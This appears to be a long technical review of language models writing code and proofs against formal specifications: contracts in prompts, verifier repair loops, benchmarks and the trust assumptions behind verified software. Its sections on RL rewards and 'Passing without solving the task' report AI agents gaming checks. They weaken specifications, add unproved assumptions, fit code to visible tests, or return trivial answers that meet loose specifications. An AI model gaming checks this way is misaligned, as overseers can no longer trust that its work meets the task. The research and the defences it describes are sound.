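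Fine-tuning the models to write contracts, then having them check and repair those contracts, brought the total gain to between 15 and 33 problems. Programs also passed about twice as often when human reviewers judged the contract correct as when they found a fault in it. Gidey and colleagues point out that an easy problem makes both a correct contract and a correct program more likely, so this difference doesn't show that better contracts caused better code.

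One of their cases does show how a bad contract can mislead a model. The problem asked for a quantity summed over every contiguous stretch of a sequence. The contract's English description was correct, but its formal expression computed the quantity only once, and the resulting program failed. When the description and the expression were both correct, the same model wrote a program that passed.

### Contracts that are known to be correct

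The gain is much larger when the contract is correct and contains facts that the description lacks. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a formal specification of each fix along with the bug report. It passed the hidden tests on 94.0% to 96.2% of the 500 tasks, depending on the specification language, up from 85.0% with the bug report alone. When Opus had to write its own specification first, it scored between 83.8% and 85.6%, no better than without one.

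The process that produced the correct specifications had access to the developers' fix and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues screened out specifications that revealed the fix, but the remaining ones still show which functions need to change. Telling Opus only where to make the change raised its score to 88.2%. With the full specification, its score was another 6.9 points higher on average.

The agents with formal specifications could also run a verifier as they worked, so this isn't purely an effect of text in a prompt. Ma and colleagues also gave Opus a specification in EARS, a template for writing requirements in structured English, without a verifier. Opus passed the tests on 97.8% of tasks, slightly more than with any of the formal languages, so on this measure text alone was enough to produce the whole gain.

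With a structured English specification, Opus's patches survived on 80.0% of tasks when an auditor searched for inputs on which they differed from the developers' patches. This was about 22 points higher than the 58.2% for Opus's unaided patches under the same kind of audit. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the 80.0% figure that structured English offers none of the benefit of a formal specification, which is too harsh. The formal conditions scored 93.6% to 95.0% on their own stricter measure, which was a proof against the specification rather than a search for differences from the developers' patch. The gap between 80% and 94% may therefore reflect the notation, the verifier or the way of scoring.

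*A Study of Preconditions and Postconditions as Design Constraints* (Newcomb, 2025) also found that contracts help. Six models wrote whole classes in Python, Java and C++. Their first attempts were significantly more accurate when they were given explicit preconditions and postconditions, and weaker models gained the most.

### What happens to invalid input

Ordinary benchmarks test only valid inputs, so they can miss one of the main things a contract adds, which is the rejection of invalid ones. Liu and colleagues suggested in passing that the preconditions they added to HumanEval could also clarify a prompt. *ContractEval* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first released as PACT, tested this idea on 364 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. It used a solver to build inputs that break chosen preconditions, and counted how often a program deliberately rejected them.

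Averaged over five open models of 12 to 15 billion parameters, the results were:

| Prompt | Invalid inputs rejected | Tasks solved on valid inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 0% | 77.7% |
| Plus preconditions in English | 30.6% | 72.2% |
| Plus preconditions and examples of invalid input | 50.9% | 71.3% |

The zero is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because Lim and colleagues kept only inputs on which a program without checks runs normally, and programmers seldom add checks that nobody asked for. The second row is more worrying because the generated code failed to catch more than two thirds of the violations even though the prompt stated the rules.

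Examples helped with this, but apparently only when the prompt also stated the preconditions. In a preliminary experiment, prompts with negative examples but no preconditions also led to no rejections. A model may not infer the general rule from an odd input that raises an error, and the rule alone may not make it clear that the code should enforce it.

One task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. The English preconditions required a non-empty string and a second string of length one. A DeepSeek model checked both lengths but not that the inputs were strings. After seeing that `remove_Occ(2.0, 3.0)` should fail, it added the type checks. (The first version would have crashed on those inputs anyway, since a number has no length in Python, so here the person gains a clearer error message and little else.)

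The extra checks lowered scores on valid inputs by about six points. Some of the checks may have been too strict and rejected input that the function should accept. When the models wrote the main logic first and added the checks in a second turn, they recovered 1.8 points on average, but their code usually rejected fewer invalid inputs.

### Why the results differ

Whether a contract adds new information explains most of this pattern. A contract that a model derives from the description can contain only what the description already implies, though it might make the model read more carefully. The contracts in Ma and colleagues' experiment could add information because they drew on the real fix. The same pattern holds for ordinary documentation. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared full, partial and missing English documentation for whole classes and found average differences of about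 3 points at most, with only 2 of 56 comparisons statistically significant. The models could probably infer most of what they needed from names and surrounding code. *Tests as Prompt* (2025), which used tests as the entire prompt for 1,000 tasks, tried adding a model-written English summary of the tests, but advised against this and the other prompting techniques it tried.

Contracts may also be less effective because models have seen far less formal logic than Python or English, though the evidence for this is thin. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open models on writing TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems. Even with the best prompting strategy, the output parsed only 26.6% of the time, but one model reached 92.3%, so the difficulty varies by model. Writing a notation is also harder than reading it. Opus 4.8 did nearly as well on tests with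 formal specifications as with structured English, which suggests that strong models can read formal notation without much trouble.

There is even less evidence for older specification languages. Z and Event-B describe systems in set theory, OCL adds constraints to software diagrams, and JML adds contracts to Java. Programmers have long had tools that generate code from such models by fixed rules. *Code Generation for Event-B* (2016) describes one that turns Event-B into Java and keeps the contracts as JML annotations. But there appear to be no controlled studies of language models writing ordinary code from these notations.

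A third possibility is that models copy the form of what they see without its meaning, which does happen with examples. In *NPUEval* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote code for a specialised AI chip from prompts whose examples used small arrays, because realistic arrays would have been too long to print. If the prompt didn't give the real sizes, GPT-4.1 wrote code for the sizes in the examples, and deleting the examples led to more working programs. Once the prompt gave the real sizes, the examples helped.

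Any official-looking block of conditions might help a model about as much as a real contract does. When Gidey and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B only one part of each repaired contract, it solved 208 problems with the preconditions, 211 with the postconditions and 204 with the invariants. It solved 213 with all three parts and 198 with none. Either each part contains most of the useful information, which seems unlikely, or some of the gain has little to do with content, but the differences are too small to tell.

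### The missing experiment

A direct comparison would give the same model the same tasks with six prompts:

1. the description alone;
2. the description and three examples;
3. the description and a correct formal contract;
4. the description and the same contract in English;
5. the description, the formal contract and the examples;
6. the description and a contract from an unrelated task.

The third and fourth prompts would separate the effect of a contract's notation from that of its content, and the sixth would show whether a block of conditions helps whatever it contains. *Construction Contracts for Generated Embedded Domain-Specific Language Programs* (2026) uses a similar design for small special-purpose languages. It keeps the checker and the generation procedure fixed to test whether any gain comes from extra training, a formatted block, or the content and names in that block.

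Liang and colleagues' ambiguous tasks would suit the experiment because each has two correct programs and a description that, in theory, favours neither. The model should not run code or use a verifier, and the scoring should cover both unseen valid inputs and invalid ones. If changing the prompt alters the result on about 5% of tasks, as in much of Gidey and colleagues' data, detecting a one-point gain with 80% probability takes roughly 4,000 tasks. Detecting a ten-point gain would take a few hundred.

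## How well do models meet a formal target, compared with a test suite?

Models do much better when they can run a checker and see what failed than when they only have a prompt describing the target. In 2025, models that passed most tests could seldom prove code correct. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 could prove nearly everything in a large set of competition problems if it could retry after a failure. Whole repositories remain harder. Models also sometimes satisfy a test suite or a verifier without doing what the person wanted.

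### The repair loop

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used a simple loop that later systems elaborate:

1. The model receives a formal specification in a file with gaps for the code and the proof.
2. It writes the code along with whatever the proof needs, such as loop invariants.
3. A script puts the model's text into the gaps and looks for known ways of bypassing the verifier.
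4. The verifier runs. If it accepts the file, the task is solved.
5. Otherwise the model receives its failed file and the error messages, and tries again. It may change the code as well as the proof.

For most tasks, models had five attempts. *AxDafny* allows 20 and shows the model its full previous attempt, along with running notes on lessons from earlier attempts. On 250 competition problems translated into Dafny, this system verified 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. *AxDafny* verified 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones.

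### A verifier's error and a failing test

Suppose a model writes the binary search `Leftmost` correctly but leaves out the third invariant, that everything from `hi` onwards is at least k. Dafny reports that it can't prove the second `ensures` line at `return -1`, because the remaining invariants don't rule out k being somewhere after `lo`. The code would pass any correct test, but the model still has to work out which fact is missing and add it before Dafny can verify the code.

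Suppose the invariants are all there but the model has written `a[mid] <= k` instead of `a[mid] < k`. Dafny reports that the loop might not maintain the invariant that everything before `lo` is less than k. The test on [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] also fails, because the code returns -1 instead of 1.

A failing test shows the model that its code gives a wrong answer for a specific input, which it can trace, but doesn't locate the mistake. The verifier's error points to a line and a condition, but doesn't show whether the code is wrong or the proof is incomplete. Tests stop giving feedback once they all pass, whereas the verifier rejects the program until the proof covers every valid input.

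In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the error messages help. They gave GPT-5.5 correct code and a correct specification for 200 problems and asked for the proofs. It proved 20.5% with ten independent attempts and 48.5% with up to ten rounds of repair, in which it saw its last failed proof and the errors. The weakest of the six models tested, GLM-4.7-Flash, stayed at 2.5% however many rounds it had, so a model needs some skill to use the messages.

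No experiment appears to have compared how well one model repairs the same programs from failing tests and from verifier errors in separate runs, so it is unknown which kind of feedback helps more per attempt.

### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They drew on earlier verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used models to translate many tasks between languages. In September 2025 they reported results for nine models on the tasks that survived quality checks:

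| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 2,166 | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

(The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, which Bursuc and colleagues scored separately.)

The widely quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27% pool the results of all nine models, so nobody using one model would have done that well. On DafnyBench, where the model restores missing annotations to 782 existing programs, the reported rise from 68% to 96% in about a year compares a single model, Claude 3 Opus in June 2024, with the pool. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%, which is still a large improvement. *AxDafny* reached 92.7% in June 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 68.5% in one attempt.

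Dafny is easier than Lean or Verus for several reasons. Its solver fills in routine steps that a Lean user has to write out. Models have trained on plenty of Lean, but mostly on mathematics. A person writing a Lean proof also sees the remaining goals change after each step, while these models received them only five times per task. Dafny's integers can't overflow, but in Verus the model must also prove that no sum overflows. Verus is also newer, so models have trained on less of it.

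The tasks also differ between languages, which limits the comparison. On tasks derived from HumanEval, the pool solved 93% in Dafny, 26% in Verus and 8% in Lean, but the Lean specifications come from a separate benchmark, CLEVER. The pool also solved only 7.6% of another 603 Lean tasks, which use a new feature for writing Hoare triples. Without those 603 tasks, the overall Lean rate would be about 33%. Some specifications also became weaker in translation, which makes them easier to satisfy. A fair comparison needs matching contracts in each language, like those in *AlgoVeri*.

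### Does an English description help too?

For one group of tasks, Bursuc and colleagues added the original English description to the formal specification. This didn't significantly improve the success rate, and the results were slightly worse on average. GPT-5's success rate fell from 76.4% to 68.8% in Dafny, for example, while the pool's fell only slightly, from 87.3% to 86.6%.

This null result concerns only whether the code passes the verifier. If a specification is too weak, a description might steer the model towards the code the person wanted without raising the verification rate. Xie and colleagues scored code with tests instead and found that the description helped. GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust for 77.4% of problems from the specification alone and for 84.5% with the description added.

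But it scored 97.5% with the description alone. All ten models in the study did worse when the description came with a correct Verus specification. Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to unfamiliar notation. Models often copied Verus's specification-only number types into the executable code, which then failed to compile.

This is the opposite of what happened on SWE-bench, where correct specifications improved Claude Opus 4.8's results. The difference is probably that bug reports leave out much more than competition problems do. The SWE-bench agents could also check their work as they went, which would expose a misplaced type immediately.

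### Writing the code, the specification and the proof

Some benchmarks also ask the model to write the specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a reviewed specification and tests of correct and incorrect outputs. In May 2025 the best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, but only 4.9% of its proofs succeeded on the first try. A model specialised in Lean proofs reached 11.2%, and 64 rounds of feedback raised the best rate to 20.1%.

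*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) has 154 tasks from an annual contest in which people specify, write and verify a program in 90 minutes. Models can attempt each task in seven verification tools. OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall, with a pass rate of 3.6% on the first attempt and 9.4% after four rounds of feedback. These rates may overstate how often models met the intended target. A solution passes if the tool reports no errors, but the model wrote the specification that the tool checks. The only safeguard against a weak specification is the model's own judgement of whether its solution fits the task description.

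*VeriContest* has a stricter design. Each of its 1,006 competition problems comes with a description, an expert-reviewed Verus specification, Rust code that the contest website accepted, a proof, and two sets of tests, one pairing inputs with correct outputs and the other pairing them with wrong outputs. To grade a model's precondition, Xie and colleagues try to prove that it and the reference precondition imply each other. They turn most postconditions into small programs, which should accept every correct output and reject every wrong one.

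In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored highest on the full task, in which the model writes the code, specification and proof from the description. It succeeded on 6.8% of problems. Its separate scores were 97.5% for code, 57.2% for specifications and 13.8% for proofs, so most of the loss was in the proofs. If success on each part were independent, these scores would give 7.7% for all three together, so they largely explain the low total.

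### What changed by late 2026

That bottleneck has since largely disappeared for programs of this size. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026) translated the VeriContest code and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems from 1,007 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, and none needed more than seven checks.

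The conditions were easier than in the original study because the agents could run Lean freely between checks and, during the main run, look at other accepted proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also ran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. Opus 5.5 proved 49 of them with up to ten attempts and no tools, using only the returned errors as feedback.

| Model and tasks | Code passes tests | Specification correct | Proof on first attempt | Proof after feedback |
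|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, VERINA (May 2025) | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5, VeriContest (May 2026) | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 48.5% (200 problems) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 50 longest VeriContest proofs (October 2026) | not measured | not measured | 36% | 98% |

Opus 5.5 may have seen the Verus proofs in training, because they had been public since May. Remembering an invariant from a Verus proof would help with the Lean proofs, but it can't fully explain the Lean result, since no Lean proofs of these theorems existed. Three other models, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proved all ten theorems in a sample at every level of reasoning effort. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts.

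These results also suggest that Lean is not inherently the hardest of the three languages for models. Its low score in September 2025 reflected the models available then and how rarely they received Lean's feedback.

The late-2026 results cover proofs that given code meets a given specification, so they don't update the 57.2% figure for writing specifications. They also concern short, self-contained programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 whole repositories, rewritten in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agent has 90 minutes to write the code and the proofs, and solves a repository only if it proves every specification.

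In August 2026 the best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, solved 27 of the 43. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, so most of its failures were due to the difficult ones that remained. In nearly all the successful runs, agents had proved intermediate results that they used in several proofs. Agents failed much more often on specifications that needed long chains of such results. The models that did so well on VeriContest in October don't yet have published scores on this benchmark.

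### Verified programs that fail the tests

A program can meet its formal specification and still fail an ordinary test suite. *AxDafny* compiled its verified solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the original contest tests. Only 38 of the 127 passed. None gave a wrong answer, but 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory.

The specifications covered the program's output but not its running time, and a slow, simple algorithm is usually easier to prove correct. Some of the slowness also comes from Dafny's translation into Python. Agents in *Vero* sometimes made the same trade, replacing an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. In five such runs they proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to work with the original code.

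A programming contest's time limit is a crude test of whether a program runs fast enough, which people care about but few formal specifications require. Verification rates and test pass rates therefore measure slightly different things, even on the same problems.

### Training models on the verifier's judgement

A verifier can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes its higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score usually comes from tests. *Re:Form* (2025) describes an early alternative in which a model writes specifications for existing Dafny code and earns a reward if the verifier finds them consistent with the code. An almost empty specification is consistent with any code, so *Re:Form* adds a reward based on which specifications logically contain others.

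Tan trained a small Qwen model to write Dafny code for given specifications. A program earned 1 point if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. The average reward on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but this overstated the improvement, because some of the programs Tan read exploited loopholes in their specifications. One specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned zero. Another contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called that function.

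Tan then used Claude Opus 4.5 to filter out unfaithful, leaky and trivial specifications, which left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. On these, the same kind of training peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A larger model with up to four attempts and access to the errors did better, solving 5.4% of new tasks before training and 31.1% after it. (The thesis's abstract gives a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% matches the final score of the single-attempt run, not this model's starting point.)

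A pass-or-fail reward has another weakness. If every attempt at a task fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, gave partial credit instead. For each category of condition c that the verifier must prove, such as postconditions or termination, they took the share r_c that it did prove, and averaged these shares with weights w_c:

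Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1 and termination has weight 0.25. Take a task with four postconditions and one termination check. A program that fails only one postcondition scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.8, where a pass-or-fail reward would give it nothing. Bonuses and penalties then put each kind of submission in its own range:

| Submission | Score |
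|---|---|
| Verifies, with the specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changes the specification | -1 to 0 |
| No submission | -1.5 |
| Assumes something it should prove | -2 or lower |

Ma and colleagues used a reward with partial credit to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on DafnyBench programs whose code they had removed. The share of new tasks it verified rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. A pass-or-fail reward raised it to 71.0%, and training the model to imitate reference proofs lowered it to 53.2%. When the code was already there and only the proof was missing, partial credit made little difference, scoring 76.7% against 75.2% for pass-or-fail. The absolute scores are somewhat optimistic because the team reported whichever checkpoint did best on the test tasks, but they did this for every method.

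None of these runs used tests as the only reward, so the experiment doesn't show that verifier rewards work better than test rewards. In the closest comparison, the model also had to fix the real repository, and the reward combined a proof about a model of the fix with the project's hidden tests. The share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, but there was no clear upward trend without the separate proof-writing model that assisted in this run. A run with the tests alone would show how much the proofs contributed.

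### Passing without solving the task

Tan's model broke no rules, since its programs met the specifications as written. Models can also game a check more directly. With tests, they can write code that handles little beyond the tested cases. With a verifier, they can weaken the statement to be proved, or add an assumption that makes the verifier accept a step without proof.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews ImpossibleBench, which provides the clearest measurement for tests. The benchmark's tests contradict the written task, so an agent can pass them only by departing from what the person asked for. Agents cheated in 54% of cases, and in 9% when they had the option to stop. The drop shows that much of the cheating depends on whether the agent has an honest alternative. Because the tasks were built to elicit cheating, the 54% rate is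 a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary work.

Measured rates of cheating are lower for formal targets, though they come from tasks that an honest agent could usually complete. In *Vero*, the grader rejected the best agent's work for cheating on about 2% of all its specifications, or 14% of those it left unproved. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of successful solutions and found no cheating that their automatic checks had missed. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes an audit of a system in which one model formalises the entry criteria of a clinical trial and another independently writes code for them. The audit found one program that called the first model's definition instead of implementing the criteria independently. This was one of about 13 apparent agreements in the weakest setup, and the audit found no such cases in the other three setups.

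### Closing the loopholes

*AxDafny* checks each submission in four stages:

1. A script confirms that every original precondition and postcondition is still there.
2. A filter rejects the Dafny constructs that let code through without proof.
3. Dafny verifies the file.
4. A second model looks for subtler tricks, such as a redefined term that makes a condition trivially true.

The first check alone would allow a submission to add a precondition that could exclude the difficult inputs. Ma and colleagues prevent this by requiring the submitted specification to match the original exactly.

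Preventing the agent from changing the specification is safer still. *Vero*'s grader copies only the sections the agent may edit into a fresh version of the repository, so edits anywhere else have no effect. Serbanuta and colleagues required each theorem statement to match the original byte for byte, allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecked every accepted proof from their main run in a clean copy.

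Both systems also let the agent report that a task is impossible. An agent working for Serbanuta and colleagues could return a theorem it believed to be false and explain why. In *Vero*, the agent can send the benchmark's curators a proof that no program could satisfy a specification. Judging by the evidence from ImpossibleBench, this option probably reduces cheating as well as exposing faulty tasks.

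Tests need different protection. Making the test files read-only stops an agent from editing them, but the agent can still write code to fit the visible cases, and no list of forbidden constructs will catch this because the code is ordinary. The usual defence is to grade with tests the agent hasn't seen, which is why Bursuc and colleagues withheld their unit tests from the models. A verifier rules out this kind of overfitting as long as the specification covers the behaviour the person cares about. If the specification is too weak, a program like the one that always returns zero can pass the exact-match check, the filter and the verifier.

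## How can a verified program still be wrong?

A proof that code meets its specification depends on assumptions about the verifier, the compiler and everything else the program relies on. A verified program can therefore be wrong because its specification doesn't match the intent, or because one of those assumptions is false. Researchers who examined verified systems built by experts found a few mistakes in the specifications and many more in the unverified code around the verified parts.

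### Four mistakes in one specification

Agarwal and colleagues use the leftmost-position task to illustrate four faulty specifications:

| Mistake | What it gets wrong | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires a strictly increasing array | Excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Too strong | Code that is wrong on repeated elements can verify |
| The precondition doesn't require a sorted array | Allows [3, 2, 3] | Too weak | A correct binary search fails to verify |
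| The postcondition doesn't allow -1 | Rejects -1 when k = 24 is absent | Too strong | No program can verify |
| The postcondition allows any position of k | Accepts 3 for k = 20, where the answer is 1 | Too weak | Code that returns the wrong match can verify |

Mistakes in the postcondition can let wrong code verify or make correct code fail. Many programmers write a binary search that returns as soon as the middle element equals k. When k is 20 and the list is [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], this code checks position 2 first and returns 2. If the postcondition allows any match, the code verifies, even though the person wanted 1, the position of the first match. If the postcondition forbids returning -1, no program that always terminates can verify. That mistake is hard to overlook, but it may send someone looking for a bug in correct code.

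Preconditions work the other way round. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a correct program may fail to verify if the specification is too strong, but this applies only to the postcondition. If p(x) is the program's output on input x, and F is again the set of allowed pairs, verification guarantees that

for every input x allowed by the precondition, (x, p(x)) ∈ F

A program is verified only for inputs that satisfy its precondition, so an overly strict precondition can hide a bug. For example, a search might be meant to return the leftmost position of k in a sorted array but stop at any match. If the precondition requires the array to be strictly increasing, k appears at most once, so any match is the leftmost and the search verifies. A verified caller would have to prove that its array is strictly increasing, which might expose the mistake, but an ordinary Python program can call the compiled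 method without proving this.

If the specification omits the requirement that the array is sorted, the program must also work on unsorted arrays. The `Leftmost` code is correct for sorted arrays, but on [3, 2, 3] with k = 2 it looks at the 2, continues to the left, finds a 3 and returns -1, although 2 is at position 1. The verifier therefore rejects it. A left-to-right search would verify, so a model that keeps trying until the verifier accepts its code might settle on one. That search would give correct answers but could be slow on the largest arrays the task allows, which have 200,000 elements.

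### Specifications that require almost nothing

A vacuous verification is an extreme case of these mistakes. Leaving out every `ensures` line has the same effect as writing `ensures true`, and other conditions that can never fail may be harder to spot than either.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a real example in Chapar, a verified database. A sample application uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. The check for this runs only when the post is non-empty, but it mistakenly tested the post again instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

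A precondition that no input satisfies is worse, because it makes every postcondition provable. In the verification condition P ⟹ wp(S, Q), a false left side makes the whole implication true. An author could come close to this by changing two comparison signs in the `requires` line of `Leftmost`:

```dafny
requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < a.Length ==> a[i] < a[j]
```

When i and j are equal, this line requires an element to be less than itself. Only the empty array satisfies it, so a body of just `return -1` meets all four `ensures` lines.

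Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, quote a case from the benchmark FaithformBench in which a model had to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false statement became a theorem.

### Specifications copied from faulty code

People also ask models to write specifications for code that already exists. A model working only from the code may describe what the code does, including its bugs. For the search that returns too early, it could correctly infer that the result is either -1 or some position of k, and write that as the postcondition. The code would verify, but both the code and the postcondition would omit the requirement that the position be leftmost. The *Re:Form* training method rewards specifications that are consistent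 with existing code, so it could reward this one.

A specification that copies the code is useful if there is a separate statement of intent to compare it with. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) ask AI models to describe existing systems in TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems. They note that such a description doesn't necessarily capture the design's requirements, so they check it against separate invariants, for example that no two threads hold the same lock at the same time. If the description is faithful and violates an invariant, the code has a bug. AI-written descriptions reproduced known bugs in five systems.

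### When the formal model is not the program

Dafny and Verus verify the code itself, but engineers often check a large concurrent system by writing a separate formal model of it and running a model checker, a program that explores the states the formal model can reach. The result applies to the real system only as far as the formal model matches it.

Etcd, one of the 11 systems in SysMoBench, is a database that runs on several servers. The servers use a protocol called Raft to agree on a single order of operations, even if some of them crash. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+*, by the benchmark's team, describes asking Claude for a formal model of Etcd's Raft code. Claude's answer passed the syntax checks and ran in the model checker, but it was the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with very little about Etcd in it. A proof about this model would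 apply to the textbook protocol and could miss a bug that Etcd's programmers introduced.

To detect such mismatches, the team records real runs of a system and cuts each record into single steps, consisting of the state before, the action and the state after. The model checker then tests whether the formal model allows each step. Claude Sonnet's formal model of ZooKeeper, which also coordinates groups of servers, had two faults:

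- ZooKeeper keeps only the latest vote from each server when choosing a leader, but the formal model kept the old votes too. It could therefore reach states that the real system never enters, which can cause false alarms.
- When a message arrives from a later election round, ZooKeeper updates its own round number and then processes the message. The formal model ignored such messages, so it left out states that occur in every election. A bug in one of those states would go unnoticed.

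In the 2025 tests, four AI models tried to describe Etcd's Raft code from a plain prompt. Only Claude Sonnet 4 produced a description that could be compared with the code, and it matched 7.7% of the code's actions. By 2026, leading models scored close to 100% on syntax across the 11 systems but averaged about 46% on agreement with the code. Specula, an agent the team is building for this work, now gets full marks on agreement and invariants.

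Even a perfect score covers only the recorded behaviour. In one run, one lock operation never occurred, so it could not be compared. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into a formal model by fixed rules, ideally with a proof that the rules are correct. Correcting a mistake in a rule then fixes every translation that uses that rule.

### What a proof takes for granted

Verification researchers call everything that a proof assumes to be correct its *trusted computing base*. If a Python web application calls the verified `Leftmost` method, the trusted parts include:

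- the specification;
- Dafny's verifier and the Z3 solver;
- Dafny's compiler;
- the Python interpreter, the operating system and the hardware;
- the application code that loads the array and must make sure it is sorted.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems: IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written in Coq, an interactive theorem prover like Lean. They found 16:

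| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code or libraries connecting the verified part to clients, the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
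| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

Many of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from a mismatch between two parts that each made sense alone. For example, Chapar's algorithms depended on a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from the users of one server.

One of the 11 bugs was a crash in code generated from a verified Coq function. The function built a list of the updates that a recovering server had missed, and it ran out of stack memory when there were more than 500,000 of them. The proof didn't cover memory use, so verified code can still fail on a real machine.

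The IronFleet specification error did no immediate harm because the code did remove duplicate requests. But Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider executing each request only once to be part of the guarantee. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a bug because application programmers generally expect that behavior. Whether the specification was too weak therefore depended on whose intent it was supposed to express.

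The build-tool bug could have let any program pass verification, even one that asserted something false. The tool read Dafny's summary, which listed no errors, and stopped before the next message, which reported that the prover had crashed. Fonseca and colleagues discovered the bug because IronFleet's download included incompatible libraries that crashed the prover.

### Verified compilers

The best-tested verified program is probably CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

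Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in the unverified front end, which reads and interprets the source code. For example, CompCert compiled the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` to 0 (false), although the comparison is always true. They also found that the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a size limit on a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the oversized numbers, so no faulty program resulted.

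CompCert's middle end, the part of the compiler that optimises code, is verified, and about six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no bugs in it. Every other compiler tested had middle-end bugs.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes later bugs, again outside the proved parts. The step that prints instructions as text sometimes put the operands of a multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. A built-in operation for copying memory could produce wrong code on four families of processors.

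They also found errors in the specifications of which registers (the processor's small storage slots) certain operations overwrite. These errors don't seem to have produced wrong code, because CompCert kept no lasting values in those registers. But as with IronFleet, a later change to the code could have made the errors harmful. A developer could have added an optimisation that kept lasting values there, and its correctness proof would still have gone through.

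Combining two verified programs doesn't necessarily produce a verified system. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, on why compiling seL4 with the verified compiler CompCert wouldn't give a complete chain of proof. The two projects use different logics, and Heiser can't be certain that they make the same assumptions about what C code means.

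Some users reduce the risk by using only the proved parts of a compiler. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that uses CompCert but strictly avoids its unproved extensions.

### Bugs in provers

A bug in the prover can undermine any proof that depends on it. Coq has had about one critical bug a year on average. Monniaux and Boulmé nevertheless think it highly unlikely that such a bug has let a mistake into CompCert. The developers would have had to trigger the bug by accident, in code that looked harmless to reviewers and failed too rarely for tests to catch.

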